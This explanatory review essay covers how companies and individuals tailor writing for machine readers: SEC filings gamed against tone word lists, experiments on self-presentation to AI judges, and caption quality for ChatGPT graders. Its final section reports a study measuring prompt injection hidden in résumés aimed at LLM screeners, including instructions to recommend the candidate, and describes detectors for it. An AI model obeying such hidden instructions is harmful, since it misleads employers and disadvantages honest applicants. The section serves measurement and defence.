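A company whose shares trade in the United States files an annual report (10-K) and shorter quarterly reports (10-Qs) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC posts them on a public website, EDGAR, so people and programs read the same reports. Besides the accounts, the reports contain a lot of prose, including a section where managers discuss the results, and many investment funds use software to score it. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked whether companies write differently when they expect software to read their reports.

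### Counting the machine readers

EDGAR logs the time of each download and the visitor's internet address. Cao and colleagues classed an address as a machine if it downloaded filings by more than 50 companies in one day or if the log identified it as a web crawler. By this measure, machine downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs in the first week after filing rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, or from 39% to 78% of all downloads in that week. The share reached 92% in the first half of 2017, when the log data end. Among large investors, the heaviest machine downloaders were Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma, hedge funds that trade on computer models.

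The cutoff is rough. These figures imply that the remaining downloads also grew about eighty-fold, from roughly 0.6 million to 47 million, so programs that stayed under the limit probably made many of them. But a program can also download a report without analysing it. The count is therefore more useful for ranking companies than for measuring how much machines read.

Cao and colleagues estimated each new report's expected machine readership from the average number of machine downloads of the company's reports over the previous four quarters. Companies could have made the same estimate, because the SEC published the log after a delay of about six months. The study doesn't show whether managers did this, but some did think about machines. Luke Ellis, the head of the hedge fund firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

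Companies with more machine readers made their reports easier for software to process. A rise of one standard deviation in expected machine readership was associated with a rise of up to 0.24 standard deviations in a score based on features such as how easily a program can separate tables from text. Downloads not attributed to machines had no such relationship with the score. To a person reading in a web browser, a low-scoring report from the restaurant chain Applebee's looks much like a high-scoring one from the Bank of Hawaii. This formatting helps machines without making reports worse for human readers, so it is harder to object to than changes in wording.

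### The word list of 2011

Researchers used to measure the tone of financial texts by counting the negative words in the Harvard General Inquirer, a general psychological dictionary. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald showed that almost three-quarters of those words are not usually negative in finance. "Liability", for example, is an ordinary accounting term. They published their own list of words that are negative in financial documents, such as "restatement" and "misstatement", which became the leading list for software that scores tone. In the average report, about 4% of the words are on the Harvard list and 1.6% are on the Loughran–McDonald list.

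The new list changed how software scored certain words, while their meaning to a human reader stayed the same. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the newly listed words after 2011, with no similar change for the Harvard words. Cao and colleagues tested this with a regression of the form

negative words per 100 = β₁(M × Post) + β₂M + controls + company effect + year effect

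where M is the logarithm of expected machine readership. Post is 1 for reports from 2012 onwards and 0 for those up to 2010, and the regression leaves out 2011. The company effect removes lasting differences in style between companies, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them, such as a recession. β₁ then measures how much more the wording changed at companies with many machine readers than at companies with few.

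| Words counted | β₁ | Change per 1,000 words when M is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Loughran–McDonald negative | −0.050 | −0.9 |
| Harvard negative | +0.029 | +0.5 |
| Loughran–McDonald minus Harvard | −0.079 | −1.4 |

The drop in Loughran–McDonald words is about 5% of their average frequency. A 40,000-word report would lose about 35 of its 650 negative words, which few people would notice. The increase in Harvard words suggests that some writers replaced Loughran–McDonald words with synonyms that are negative only on the Harvard list. This would be a clear case of gaming, because it improves the score while leaving the meaning much the same for a human reader. But the increase disappears when the regression compares companies within an industry instead of following each company over time, so the evidence that writers swapped words is weaker than the evidence that they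 avoided Loughran–McDonald words.

Before 2011, the gap between the two word counts followed parallel trends in the third of reports with the most expected machine readers and the third with the fewest. The trends then diverged. Loughran and McDonald had also published lists of words that convey litigation, uncertainty, and weak or strong confidence, and companies with many machine readers used fewer words from each of these lists too.

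Cao and colleagues argue that the publication date was close to random, because finance papers take about three years to appear and the delay varies widely. A draft had been online since 2009, so some people could have used the list before publication. But other researchers had cited the paper only 10 times before 2011, compared with 243 times by 2013, so most users of the list probably adopted it after publication.

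### Newer software and spoken calls

In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that interprets words in the context of the whole sentence, so replacing a single listed word has less effect on it. Cao and colleagues used FinBERT, a version trained on financial text, to count negative sentences in the management discussions of annual reports from 2016 to 2019, leaving out 2018. Because their download data stopped in 2017, they used two other measures of machine readership: the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised AI jobs, and the proportion of people with information technology degrees in the states where its investors were headquartered.

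On both measures, companies with more AI-equipped investors reduced their negative sentences more after BERT appeared. This evidence is weaker than the word-list result because it covers only one year after BERT's release. Companies are also unlikely to have tested their 2019 reports on FinBERT, since the paper describing it dates from 2020. They may have learned what language models tend to rate as negative, or become more upbeat for another reason.

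Cao and colleagues also analysed 43,462 recordings of calls in which managers discussed earnings with investors between 2010 and 2016. They used open-source software to rate how positive and excited the voices sounded. A rise of one standard deviation in expected machine readership went with a rise of 0.28 standard deviations in positivity, even after they accounted for whether earnings had beaten forecasts. The link with excitement was much weaker. Unlike the word list, the calls had no before-and-after comparison, so it is harder to tell whether machine listeners caused the difference. Managers at companies with many machine readers may simply have been better trained at speaking.

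### One text for two audiences

In the earlier two-reader example, either a person or an AI judged each letter, but a company report reaches both, and the company doesn't know how much each will affect its share price. When a company removes a word because of the software, people don't see that word either. Someone who reads about a "revision" to the accounts instead of a "restatement" may think the problem is smaller, even if the writer chose the word only for the software.

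Cao and colleagues give a model of the company's decision. Software receives a signal equal to the company's true value, plus the tone of the report, plus noise from text that is hard to process. The company chooses its average tone, a, and can pay to reduce the variance of the noise, N, from its starting level N₀. It maximises

kE[p] − c₁a² − c₂(N − N₀)²

where p is the share price, k is how much managers care about it, c₁ is the cost of a flattering tone, such as the risk of a lawsuit, and c₂ is the cost of better formatting. Let V be the variance of the company's value before the report appears. In the version with a single machine trader, each unit of tone raises the expected price by V/(2(V + N)), because the trader buys more shares when the signal is higher. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal cost gives the best tone:

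a* = kV / (4c₁(V + N))

If the noise is as large as the uncertainty about the company (N = V), the best tone is k/(8c₁). If better formatting removes the noise entirely, the best tone doubles to k/(4c₁). Formatting that helps software read the facts also makes the software respond more strongly to tone, so a harmless change in formatting increases the incentive to adjust tone, which is less harmless.

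The result depends on investors not fully correcting for the flattering tone. If they knew how much to expect and discounted it, the company would gain nothing on average and would be worse off for having used the tone. Cao and colleagues extend the model to include human traders, but assume that tone aimed at machines does not affect what people perceive. This assumption is reasonable for invisible formatting but much less so for prose.

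Machine readers also affect investors who don't use them. When expected machine readership was one standard deviation higher, the first trade in the profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner after a report appeared. The gap between the prices at which people could buy and sell the shares widened by an extra 0.14 percentage points. Cao and colleagues attribute this to dealers protecting themselves against traders who have already processed the report. A person who traded in those first minutes therefore paid more, although everyone had access to the report at the same time.

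### Financing needs and litigation risk

The model predicts that companies will tailor their reports more when the share price matters more to them, and less when a flattering tone is riskier. To test the first prediction, Cao and colleagues looked at the 25% of companies with the largest increases in borrowing and share sales. The link between machine readership and easily processed formatting was about 40% stronger among these companies than among the others. Their shift away from Loughran–McDonald words was about a third larger, but the evidence for that difference is weaker (one-sided p = 0.07).

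Companies in the industries with the highest predicted risk of litigation, a quarter of the total, shifted 40% less than the others. Shareholders who lose money can use an overly cheerful report as evidence in court, so these companies have more reason to be careful. They may also have had more lawsuits and accounting problems to report, which would have left fewer negative words that they could cut.

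These risks help explain why investors can still learn something from a report's tone, even though cover letters became less informative once they were easy to tailor. A company in real trouble has to weigh the benefit of a better score against the chance of being sued later.

### Other reasons for a change in tone

Companies were recovering from the financial crisis when the Loughran–McDonald list appeared, so they may simply have had less bad news to report. Cao and colleagues checked this by accounting for misstatements, bankruptcies and forced CEO departures. The estimated difference between the two lists barely changed, from −0.079 to −0.078.

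Company size is harder to rule out as an explanation. Large companies attract more machine downloads, and they also have bigger legal and investor-relations departments. The main regression adjusts for size, but not for the possibility that large companies changed their style more than small ones after 2011. If they did so for reasons unrelated to machine readers, the regression would still attribute some of the change to machine readers. Repeating the test with human downloads in place of machine downloads would have helped. If human downloads had predicted the same shift in wording, machine readers would be a less likely cause.

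The contrast between the two lists is also weaker evidence of tailoring for machines than it seems. Cao and colleagues treat the Harvard list as a guide to how people perceive tone, but people don't count words from any list. Loughran and McDonald had shown that share prices respond less favourably to reports with more of their negative words, so a manager who learned this had a reason to avoid those words whoever was reading. Tailoring for machines is still the most likely explanation for much of the shift, given its timing and its concentration among companies with many machine readers.

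It is less clear whether reports became less informative. Cao and colleagues found that the Loughran–McDonald word count predicted share returns less well after 2011. This fits performative prediction, because publishing the list changed the texts investors later applied it to. But trading signals often become less predictive after publication anyway, as more investors use them and prices adjust sooner, so the finding doesn't show how much of the decline came from companies gaming the list.

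### Reports since ChatGPT

Chatbots made it easy for investors without specialist software to have a machine read a report. Keren Bar-Hava, a business professor at the Hebrew University, examined 108 management discussions from 27 large US companies between 2021 and 2024. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about lawsuits against company directors, she found that the tone became more positive even when results got worse, and that the weakest companies often wrote the most positive reports. She believes they were writing for algorithms. But the sample is small, and the blog describes no comparison with companies that expected fewer machine readers. Managers with poor results also had reasons to sound positive to human readers.

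A company can also respond to an AI reader by writing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, a working paper presented by Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor at Washington University in St. Louis, models a company that doesn't know whether an AI or a person will process its news. The published models of strategic classification leave out this uncertainty. However, the company in Bertomeu's paper decides only whether to disclose the news, not how to word it.

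In the model, an AI reader never overlooks a disclosure, as a person might, but it may hallucinate one when a company stays silent. This makes silence more attractive to a company with bad news, because investors may mistake it for one that has announced something better. Investors who know about hallucinations also trust real announcements less, so a company with middling news gains less by publishing it. More companies therefore stay silent as the chance of an AI reader rises.

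The working paper tests this using forecasts that managers issued between 2021 and 2023. It compares companies followed by financial analysts with technical training, who are more likely to use AI, with companies that had no such analysts. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the first group issued fewer forecasts relative to the second, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate. Before the launch, the trends in the two groups had not differed. Investors processed the remaining forecasts faster, but share prices did not become significantly more informative overall.

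Analysts' training is only an indirect sign that they used AI to read. Their own reports provide little further evidence. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) found detectable AI text in only 105 of 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024, but an analyst can use a chatbot to read a filing without using it to write. Companies with technically trained analysts may also have faced more uncertainty about their own business once ChatGPT appeared, which would be another reason to stop forecasting. The hallucinations that the researchers measured came from GPT-3.5. Newer models hallucinate less, so hallucinations are probably a weaker reason to withhold forecasts now.

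Companies also use AI to write their communications, though apparently more in some kinds than in others. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites estimates that detectable LLM assistance in corporate press releases had reached up to 24% by late 2024. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions informal analyses that found AI text in the prepared remarks of earnings calls but little sign of it in SEC filings. Legal risk may explain part of the difference, since lawyers review filings closely and companies reuse much of the wording from year to year.

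Text written by an AI is not necessarily tailored to AI readers. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that AI-generated language was more positive than other language, but that managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it. Calls with more AI-generated language had smaller errors in analysts' forecasts and narrower gaps between buying and selling prices. These associations were stronger when the chief executive's own style was unclear or inconsistent in tone. A more positive tone can therefore accompany a clearer message, so a rise in positive words does not by itself show that a company is trying to manipulate its readers.

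## Experiments that tell people whether a person or an AI will judge them

Company reports can't easily show that machine readers cause a change in wording, because companies with many machine readers differ from the rest in other ways. An experimenter can choose each participant's judge at random and tell them who it is, so any average difference between the groups comes from the judge, not from differences between the people in them. These experiments have measured how people describe themselves, how much they write and how hard they work.

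### Describing oneself to an AI

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. Goergen and colleagues call this the *AI assessment effect*.

In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. Half read that an AI would assess them, and the other half read that a person would. Neither group learned what the task was. They then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. The AI group scored 0.41 points higher on the analytical statements and 0.62 points lower on the intuitive ones.

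The table gives the analytical self-ratings from this study and three others, all on 7-point scales. The effect size d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. (The original scale in Study 2 ran the other way.)

| Study | Participants | AI assessor | Human assessor | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: real job advertisement | 278 | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
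| Study 1: college application | 513 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Study 2: job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 5.46 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| Study 3: first of two sessions | 1,138 | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

The pilot is the most realistic of the four, but its results are the easiest to doubt. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event-planning jobs on Upwork, a freelancing site, and said that an AI would assess applications for one and a person for the other. They invited 1,861 freelancers, most of whom did not apply. The AI assessor might have put off intuitive people more than analytical ones, so the two jobs could have attracted different applicants even if nobody changed their self-description.

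The choice of judge affects who applies. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026), people wrote a job application and then decided whether to submit it under each of four arrangements, from a human evaluator alone to ChatGPT alone. The share who applied was 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men with ChatGPT alone than with a human alone. The drop came mainly from people who disliked competing. Women in that group applied least often, although ChatGPT gave their applications the best scores.

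Study 3 avoids this problem by following the same people over time. Participants described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and some had a different assessor the second time. Those people rated themselves 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. Another group, whose first session didn't mention assessment, averaged 5.42 in that session. People therefore exaggerated a little for a human assessor and more for an AI.

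To see how this might affect hiring, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts anyone with a score above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would pass only if an AI assessed them. This figure can't be applied directly to real applicants, because some people cross a cutoff just by answering the same questions slightly differently on another day, and some of them cross it in the opposite direction. The calculation also assumes a fixed cutoff. An employer with ten jobs to fill would choose the same ten people if every applicant raised their score by the same amount. The choice changes when some applicants exaggerate more than others, and suitable people who describe themselves accurately then lose out.

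People can claim to be both analytical and intuitive on a rating scale, so the 1,789 people in Study 4 had to choose between the two. They applied to join a real pool of research participants by ranking four analytical and four intuitive attributes from most to least descriptive of themselves. The score was the sum of the ranks of the analytical attributes, from 10 if they took the top four places to 26 if they took the bottom four. Goergen and colleagues used the same task in three later studies, each with a third group.

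| Study | Median score, algorithm | Median score, person | Median score, third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 18 | – |
| 5a | 18 | 20 | 20: questioned their expectations of the algorithm |
| 5b | 19 | 20 | 21: explained how an algorithm might value intuition |
| 6 | 18 | 20 | 19: AI first, then a person decides |

Moving one analytical attribute up two places, for example, gives a difference of 2. The effect sizes for the algorithm condition compared with the person condition are small (r between 0.06 and 0.15) but always in the same direction.

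None of these studies measured written prose. Changing a rating is easier than making a cover letter more analytical, which requires finding different things to say. The studies show how people want to present themselves to an AI, but not how much they would rewrite a text to do so.

### What people think an AI rewards

Participants in Study 1 also rated how much their assessor would value analytical qualities over intuitive ones. The average was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human, a much larger gap than the 0.41-point difference in participants' analytical self-ratings. Statistically, what participants thought their assessor valued accounted for 0.30 points of that difference. This doesn't prove that the belief changed how they described themselves, so Goergen and colleagues tried changing the belief.

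In Study 5a, some of the participants who expected an algorithm to assess them first listed reasons they might be wrong about its strengths. They then ranked their attributes much as participants who expected a human did. In Study 5b, some participants read that it was a "misjudgment" to think an algorithm could not process emotions and intuition, and explained why it might be able to. They presented themselves as less analytical than participants who expected a human.

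These results support the idea that beliefs drive the effect, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The instructions in Study 5b came close to telling people what to emphasise. The writing exercises also led many people to quit. In Study 5a, 196 people dropped out of the third group, compared with 27 and 28 in the others, and those who stayed may have been more willing to follow a hint.

Some job seekers instead expect an AI to look for keywords. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, 41 Reddit users and 9 interviewees described deliberately using certain keywords. One Reddit user thought the interview was "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases". Someone who expects an AI to count keywords will write a different answer from someone who expects it to judge logic, and both may be wrong about a modern LLM. As in the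 models of misperceived rules, they may then spend effort on changes that the real judge does not reward.

Greater familiarity with AI may not remove these beliefs. In Study 2, the effect did not vary detectably with people's knowledge of AI, their attitude to it or how often they used it, but it was stronger among younger people.

### Captions for ChatGPT or for a graduate student

Almog and colleagues measured what people actually wrote. In November 2024, they paid 208 online workers to describe 20 photographs of daily life in 150 to 400 characters each. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Of the workers, 105 knew that ChatGPT would score their captions and 103 knew that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Both groups had the same criteria: captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate.

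After the experiment, ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions from 0 to 9, whichever judge the writer had expected.

| | Writer expected ChatGPT | Writer expected a person |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
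| Average grade from the graduate students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote more in less time than those who expected a person. Human graders preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, while AI graders preferred those written for people.

Length explains part of the disagreement. An extra 100 characters raised the graduate students' grades by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by about 0.5. Captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so length alone should have raised their grades by about 0.22 points from the students and about 0.11 from ChatGPT. The students graded them only 0.10 points higher, and ChatGPT graded them 0.27 points lower. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of the same length, both kinds of grader gave lower scores to those written for ChatGPT, by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation depending on the grader and the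 settings.

Whether this is worse work depends on what the employer wants. The writers probably chose the length of their captions partly with the judge in mind, so holding length constant removes part of the announcement's effect. An employer who trusts human graders and has plenty of space would have done slightly better by announcing ChatGPT, while one who needs short captions would have done better by announcing a human judge.

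The workers also seem to have misjudged the human graders. Almog and colleagues suggest that the workers wrote less for a person because they expected a person to prefer concise captions, but the graduate students who graded the captions rewarded length more than ChatGPT did.

The time savings came from pasting. Captions without pasted text took almost three times as long as those with it, and when Almog and colleagues analyzed the two kinds separately, the judge made no difference to the time. Pasting was their main sign that a worker had used an outside tool, such as a chatbot. Only 26 of the 208 workers pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, but they must account for about three-quarters of all the captions with pasted text. The groups differed by roughly 200 pasted captions, which is as many as ten people would produce by pasting in every round, so a slightly different draw of workers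 could have made the gap much larger or smaller.

Workers did not readily admit to using chatbots. When asked directly, 13 said they had used a tool like ChatGPT. But when Almog and colleagues offered $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 predicted that it would.

Employers have a strong reason to use an AI judge even if the work gets slightly worse. Grading every caption with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming and running the script. The three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

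### Why people might work less hard for an AI

Believing that ChatGPT was a lenient judge gave workers no reason to write worse captions, because Almog and colleagues paid for the top 30% of captions under the same judge. If ChatGPT added a point to every grade, the order would stay the same and so would the winners. Leniency could have mattered if every caption with a grade of 7 or more had earned a bonus, because a worker who expected the extra point could have aimed for a 6 and still expected to be paid.

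This rules out leniency as an explanation only if leniency helps everyone equally. If workers expect the judge to give almost every caption full marks, they may conclude that it can't distinguish good captions from average ones, so extra care would do little to improve a caption's rank.

A simple model shows how such a belief could reduce effort. Let e be a worker's effort, let e²/2 be its cost, and let s be the amount by which each unit of effort raises the expected reward. The worker chooses e to maximise

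se − e²/2

and the best choice is e = s. A worker who thinks that an AI is half as good as a person at recognising quality, and so halves s, will put in half the effort. How generous the judge is on average does not matter.

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food bank and told them that either an AI or a group of people would evaluate the messages. Some volunteers could also earn money for good ratings. Among those who gave food shortages a lower priority than the typical volunteer did, people who expected an AI judge spent 36 seconds less on writing when no money was offered and 40 seconds less when it was, a drop of 12–14%. Among the more committed volunteers, expecting an AI judge had no detectable effect. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance.

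Volunteers rated the AI as worse than people at identifying effective messages. Among the less committed, this belief accounted for about a quarter of the drop in writing time. Doubts about fairness and transparency explained less, and most of the drop was unexplained. Writing time is an imperfect measure of effort, since someone who pastes in a chatbot's draft finishes sooner. Without pay, the less committed volunteers' messages scored only 3.5 points out of 100 lower when an AI was the judge. With pay, there was no clear difference.

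People may also value a human's approval for its own sake. Almog and colleagues asked workers how happy a high score made them, apart from the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 when the judge was a person and 4.09 when it was ChatGPT. This fits their finding that captions of the same length were better when people wrote them for a person, but it doesn't show that wanting approval caused the difference.

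Embarrassment about using AI is a more likely reason for the difference in pasting. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a field experiment with 450 Upwork workers, people categorised images with the help of AI recommendations. They followed the recommendations less often when their reliance on AI was visible to a human reviewer whose feedback would influence who got a second job. Workers in the caption experiment may similarly have worried that a person would disapprove of a chatbot's prose. But embarrassment can't explain why the captions for ChatGPT were worse, because the graduate students gave pasted captions higher grades.

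### Choosing what to emphasise and how hard to try

Goergen and colleagues found a change in how people portray themselves, which is compatible with the changes in length, quality and tool use that Almog and colleagues found. In exploratory questions in Study 3, people who expected an AI to judge them also said they would put less effort into their work and be less creative.

But the experiments suggest different remedies. In Studies 5a and 5b, changing what people believed an algorithm valued removed or reversed the effect. Abel and colleagues similarly told some of the unpaid volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would judge how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable their messages were. These volunteers were about 20 percentage points more likely to think that emotional language and anecdotes would earn a good rating than volunteers who knew only that an AI would judge them. Yet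 they did not spend more time writing or rate the AI as any fairer or more effective.

These results make sense if people decide what to emphasise based on what they think the judge values, and how hard to try based on how well they think it recognises good work. A volunteer can believe that an AI rewards moving stories and still doubt that it can tell a moving story from a clumsy one. An employer who publishes an AI's criteria may therefore get applications that are more relevant but no more careful.

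### Warning writers about AI detection

Researchers can also tell writers that software will check how a text was produced instead of how good it is. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 21 people a chatbot and asked each to write one opinion piece for remote work and one against it. Twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their work. Another 251 people compared pieces by warned and unwarned writers, two at a time, and chose which seemed human. They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

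Warned writers still used the chatbot, exchanging more messages with it on average than unwarned writers and spending about two minutes longer on each piece. In both groups, the typical piece closely matched something the chatbot had written. Tabach measured features such as sentence length and the use of "I", and found no clear difference that would explain the readers' choices.

The result depends on one warned writer who never used the chatbot. Readers picked this writer's two pieces as human about three-quarters of the time. Without them, the figure for warned writers falls to 52.11%, which is not significantly different from chance at the usual 5% level under the same test (p ≈ 0.07). The test also treats all the comparisons as independent, although they involve only 41 pieces, so it overstates the certainty of both figures. Tabach assigned the warning to every second participant instead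 of at random, and being caught had no consequences.

Higher stakes do not always stop people from using AI. AI-written essays are widespread in real university applications, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). In one part of the study, admissions officers rated 100 essays that applicants had submitted in 2023 or 2024, half of them AI-written. Most officers could tell the two kinds apart, though imperfectly.

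### The missing experiment on an uncertain reader

Almog and colleagues told every writer who the judge would be, and Goergen and colleagues did so in nearly all of their experiments. These experiments cover only p = 0 and p = 1, where p is the writer's estimate of the chance of an AI reader, so they don't show how people write when they are unsure. The earlier two-reader example, in which visible tailoring helps the applicant when p is above 0.375, shows why behavior in between can't be inferred from the two ends. The table compares three ways an applicant might decide whether to tailor a letter for an AI.

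| How the applicant decides | p = 0 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the chances | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prepares for the worst case | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Assumes an AI if one is possible | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An experiment that tells applicants who will judge them covers only the first and last columns, where all three applicants behave alike, so it can't show which of the three real applicants resemble. If real applicants prepare for the worst, an employer could prevent most visible tailoring by having people read a small share of the letters. If they assume an AI whenever one is possible, even a slight chance of an AI reader would lead to as much tailoring as certainty does.

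Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real job applicants who had taken a game-based assessment from a company that didn't say who or what would assess them. Applicants rated the assessor on a scale from entirely human to entirely algorithmic, and those who suspected more involvement by an algorithm reported adjusting their behaviour more. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in reported adjustment. The correlation might also arise because people who like to adjust their behaviour are more inclined to suspect an algorithm.

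In Study 6, some participants learned that an AI would assess them in the first stages and a person would make the final decision. Their median score on the ranking task was 19, compared with 18 in the AI group and 20 in the human group. These participants could expect to face both an AI and a person, so they had reason to satisfy both, which differs from having an even chance of either reader. Irlenbusch and colleagues also varied how much influence the AI had, not how likely it was to be the reader. Their participants wrote the application before choosing among the arrangements, so they could not adapt the text to the arrangement.

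The closest design so far is in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), where 1,395 people bid for a prize in an auction in which the loser also pays. Some knew whether their opponent was a human or an AI, some knew only that there was an even chance of either, and some knew nothing about the opponent. All the information was true. When people knew that the opponent was or might be human, the typical final price rose by 6.7% of the value of the prize. When they knew that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally, the price fell by 8.8%. Describing the opponent only as "an AI" had no detectable effect.

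In their main analysis, Ferraz and Houf grouped bidders who were told their opponent was an AI with those told it might be, so that analysis doesn't show whether an even chance has half the effect of certainty. Bidding also differs from writing because a bidder can respond to the opponent's moves, while a writer has to finish before the reader starts.

No published experiment appears to have varied the probability (p) that an AI will judge a written text. One could adapt the caption task by telling writers, truthfully, that the chance of an AI judge was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and choosing the judge at random after they submitted their captions. The best 30% of captions under each judge would earn a bonus, to keep the incentives equal. Both kinds of judge would grade every caption, to show how much tailoring a caption to one judge raised its grade from that judge and lowered its grade from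 the other. Another group would be told nothing about the judge and would have to estimate p themselves, as most applicants do.

The experimenter would need to ask the other groups for their estimates too, because people don't always believe what they read. In the auction experiment, 61.4% of people told that their opponent was human guessed afterwards that it was an AI. The study would also have to be large. Almog and colleagues found a difference in length of 0.278 standard deviations between no chance of an AI and certainty of one. If length rose steadily with p, an even chance would produce half that difference, and detecting it equally reliably would take about four times as many writers in each group.

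## Résumés with text meant only for screening software

Some job applicants, not knowing whether a person or software will read their résumés, add text that only software will find. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés for such text. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, which first removed names and contact details. A *matching set* of 83,277 résumés passed through hireEZ's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. A *tracking set* of 113,405 résumés, covering July 2019 to December 2025, came from the systems employers use to store and sort applications.

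The researchers' software flagged 2,030 résumés as containing text hidden to influence screening. These made up 1.19% of the matching set and 0.91% of the tracking set. The researchers divided the hidden text into two types. *Instruction injection* is prompt injection that tells the model what to do, such as recommend the candidate. *Data injection* adds concealed content, such as a list of skills, without giving an order. Data injection made up 90.5% of cases in the matching set and 95.7% in the tracking set.

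### Detecting text that people don't see

PDFs made without intent to deceive can also contain words too faint or small for people to notice, such as decorative lettering and watermark fragments left by conversion programs. A useful detector therefore has to identify both whether people can see the text and why it is there.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The Hybrid Cascade Detector starts with fixed rules that measure each piece of text's size, its contrast with the background and how much of it is visible on the displayed page. Only about 2% of résumés fail these checks. An LLM then reads only the flagged excerpts and decides whether each looks like attempted manipulation or a design accident.

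The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer gives a model that can process images both pictures of the pages, which show what a person would see, and the text that software extracts from the file. The model looks for extracted words that are missing from the pictures and judges whether someone hid them on purpose. This can catch forms of concealment that the fixed rules don't cover, but the model sometimes flags plainly visible text as missing, especially in long documents.

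Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés in the matching set. The researchers then checked some of these by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Page comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks imply that 86.1% of the cascade's detections are correct, compared with 92.7% for the page comparison. The cascade takes about 1.4 seconds and costs about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, while the page comparison takes about 25 seconds and costs about 1.3 cents. Zhang and colleagues used the cascade for the full count, which cost about $20 in total.

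They describe the resulting 1% as a conservative lower bound, but the count could be too high or too low. If only 86.1% of the 2,030 detections are correct, the real number is about 1,750, or 0.9% of all résumés. Finding no hidden text in a sample of 100 unflagged résumés also doesn't rule out its presence in up to 3% of all unflagged résumés, which would bring the true share to about 4%.

Tools designed to detect prompt injection in any kind of text did badly on résumés. In a test with 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text, one tool found seven cases and another found five. A third found 87, but it flagged more than 90% of all the résumés. These tools look for suspicious wording, and a hidden list of programming languages is worded like a visible one. The test doesn't show how many cases the two new detectors miss, because the researchers took the 100 résumés with hidden text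 from those that both detectors had already flagged.

### Why most hidden text gives no instructions

Hidden keywords are older than LLM screening. Website owners were using invisible text to mislead search engines 25 years ago, as Walsh notes in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026). Zhang and colleagues found hidden skills and experience in résumés from 2019, when applicants would have been aiming at keyword searches and programs that match candidates to jobs. The term "prompt injection" doesn't fit these early cases well, since there was usually no language model to steer.

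The old method of hiding skills in a résumé also suits an applicant who knows that employers use software but not which kind, because hidden skills could influence a simple word counter or a modern LLM. A hidden instruction can work only if an LLM receives it, and many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as education and work history. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this step often discards instructions but keeps skills.

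| Reader | Hidden skills | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Can add matches | Almost never matters |
| Program that fills in fields and scores them | Can add entries to the skills field | Probably lost |
| LLM that receives the full text | Can count as evidence | Can change the result, unless the model ignores it |
| Person looking at the page | No effect unless noticed | No effect unless noticed |

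An applicant who hides skills therefore doesn't need to guess the type of software correctly. Even among the few who used instructions, about 60% hedged by combining several techniques. About 28% only asked to be hired. None used the strings of apparent nonsense that researchers generate by computer to steer a particular model. Those generally require more knowledge of the model than an applicant has.

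Hidden instructions appeared in 9.5% of cases in the recent matching set and 4.3% in the tracking set. They may be spreading as more employers adopt LLMs. But by these percentages, only about 140 résumés across both sets contained them, or one in 1,400.

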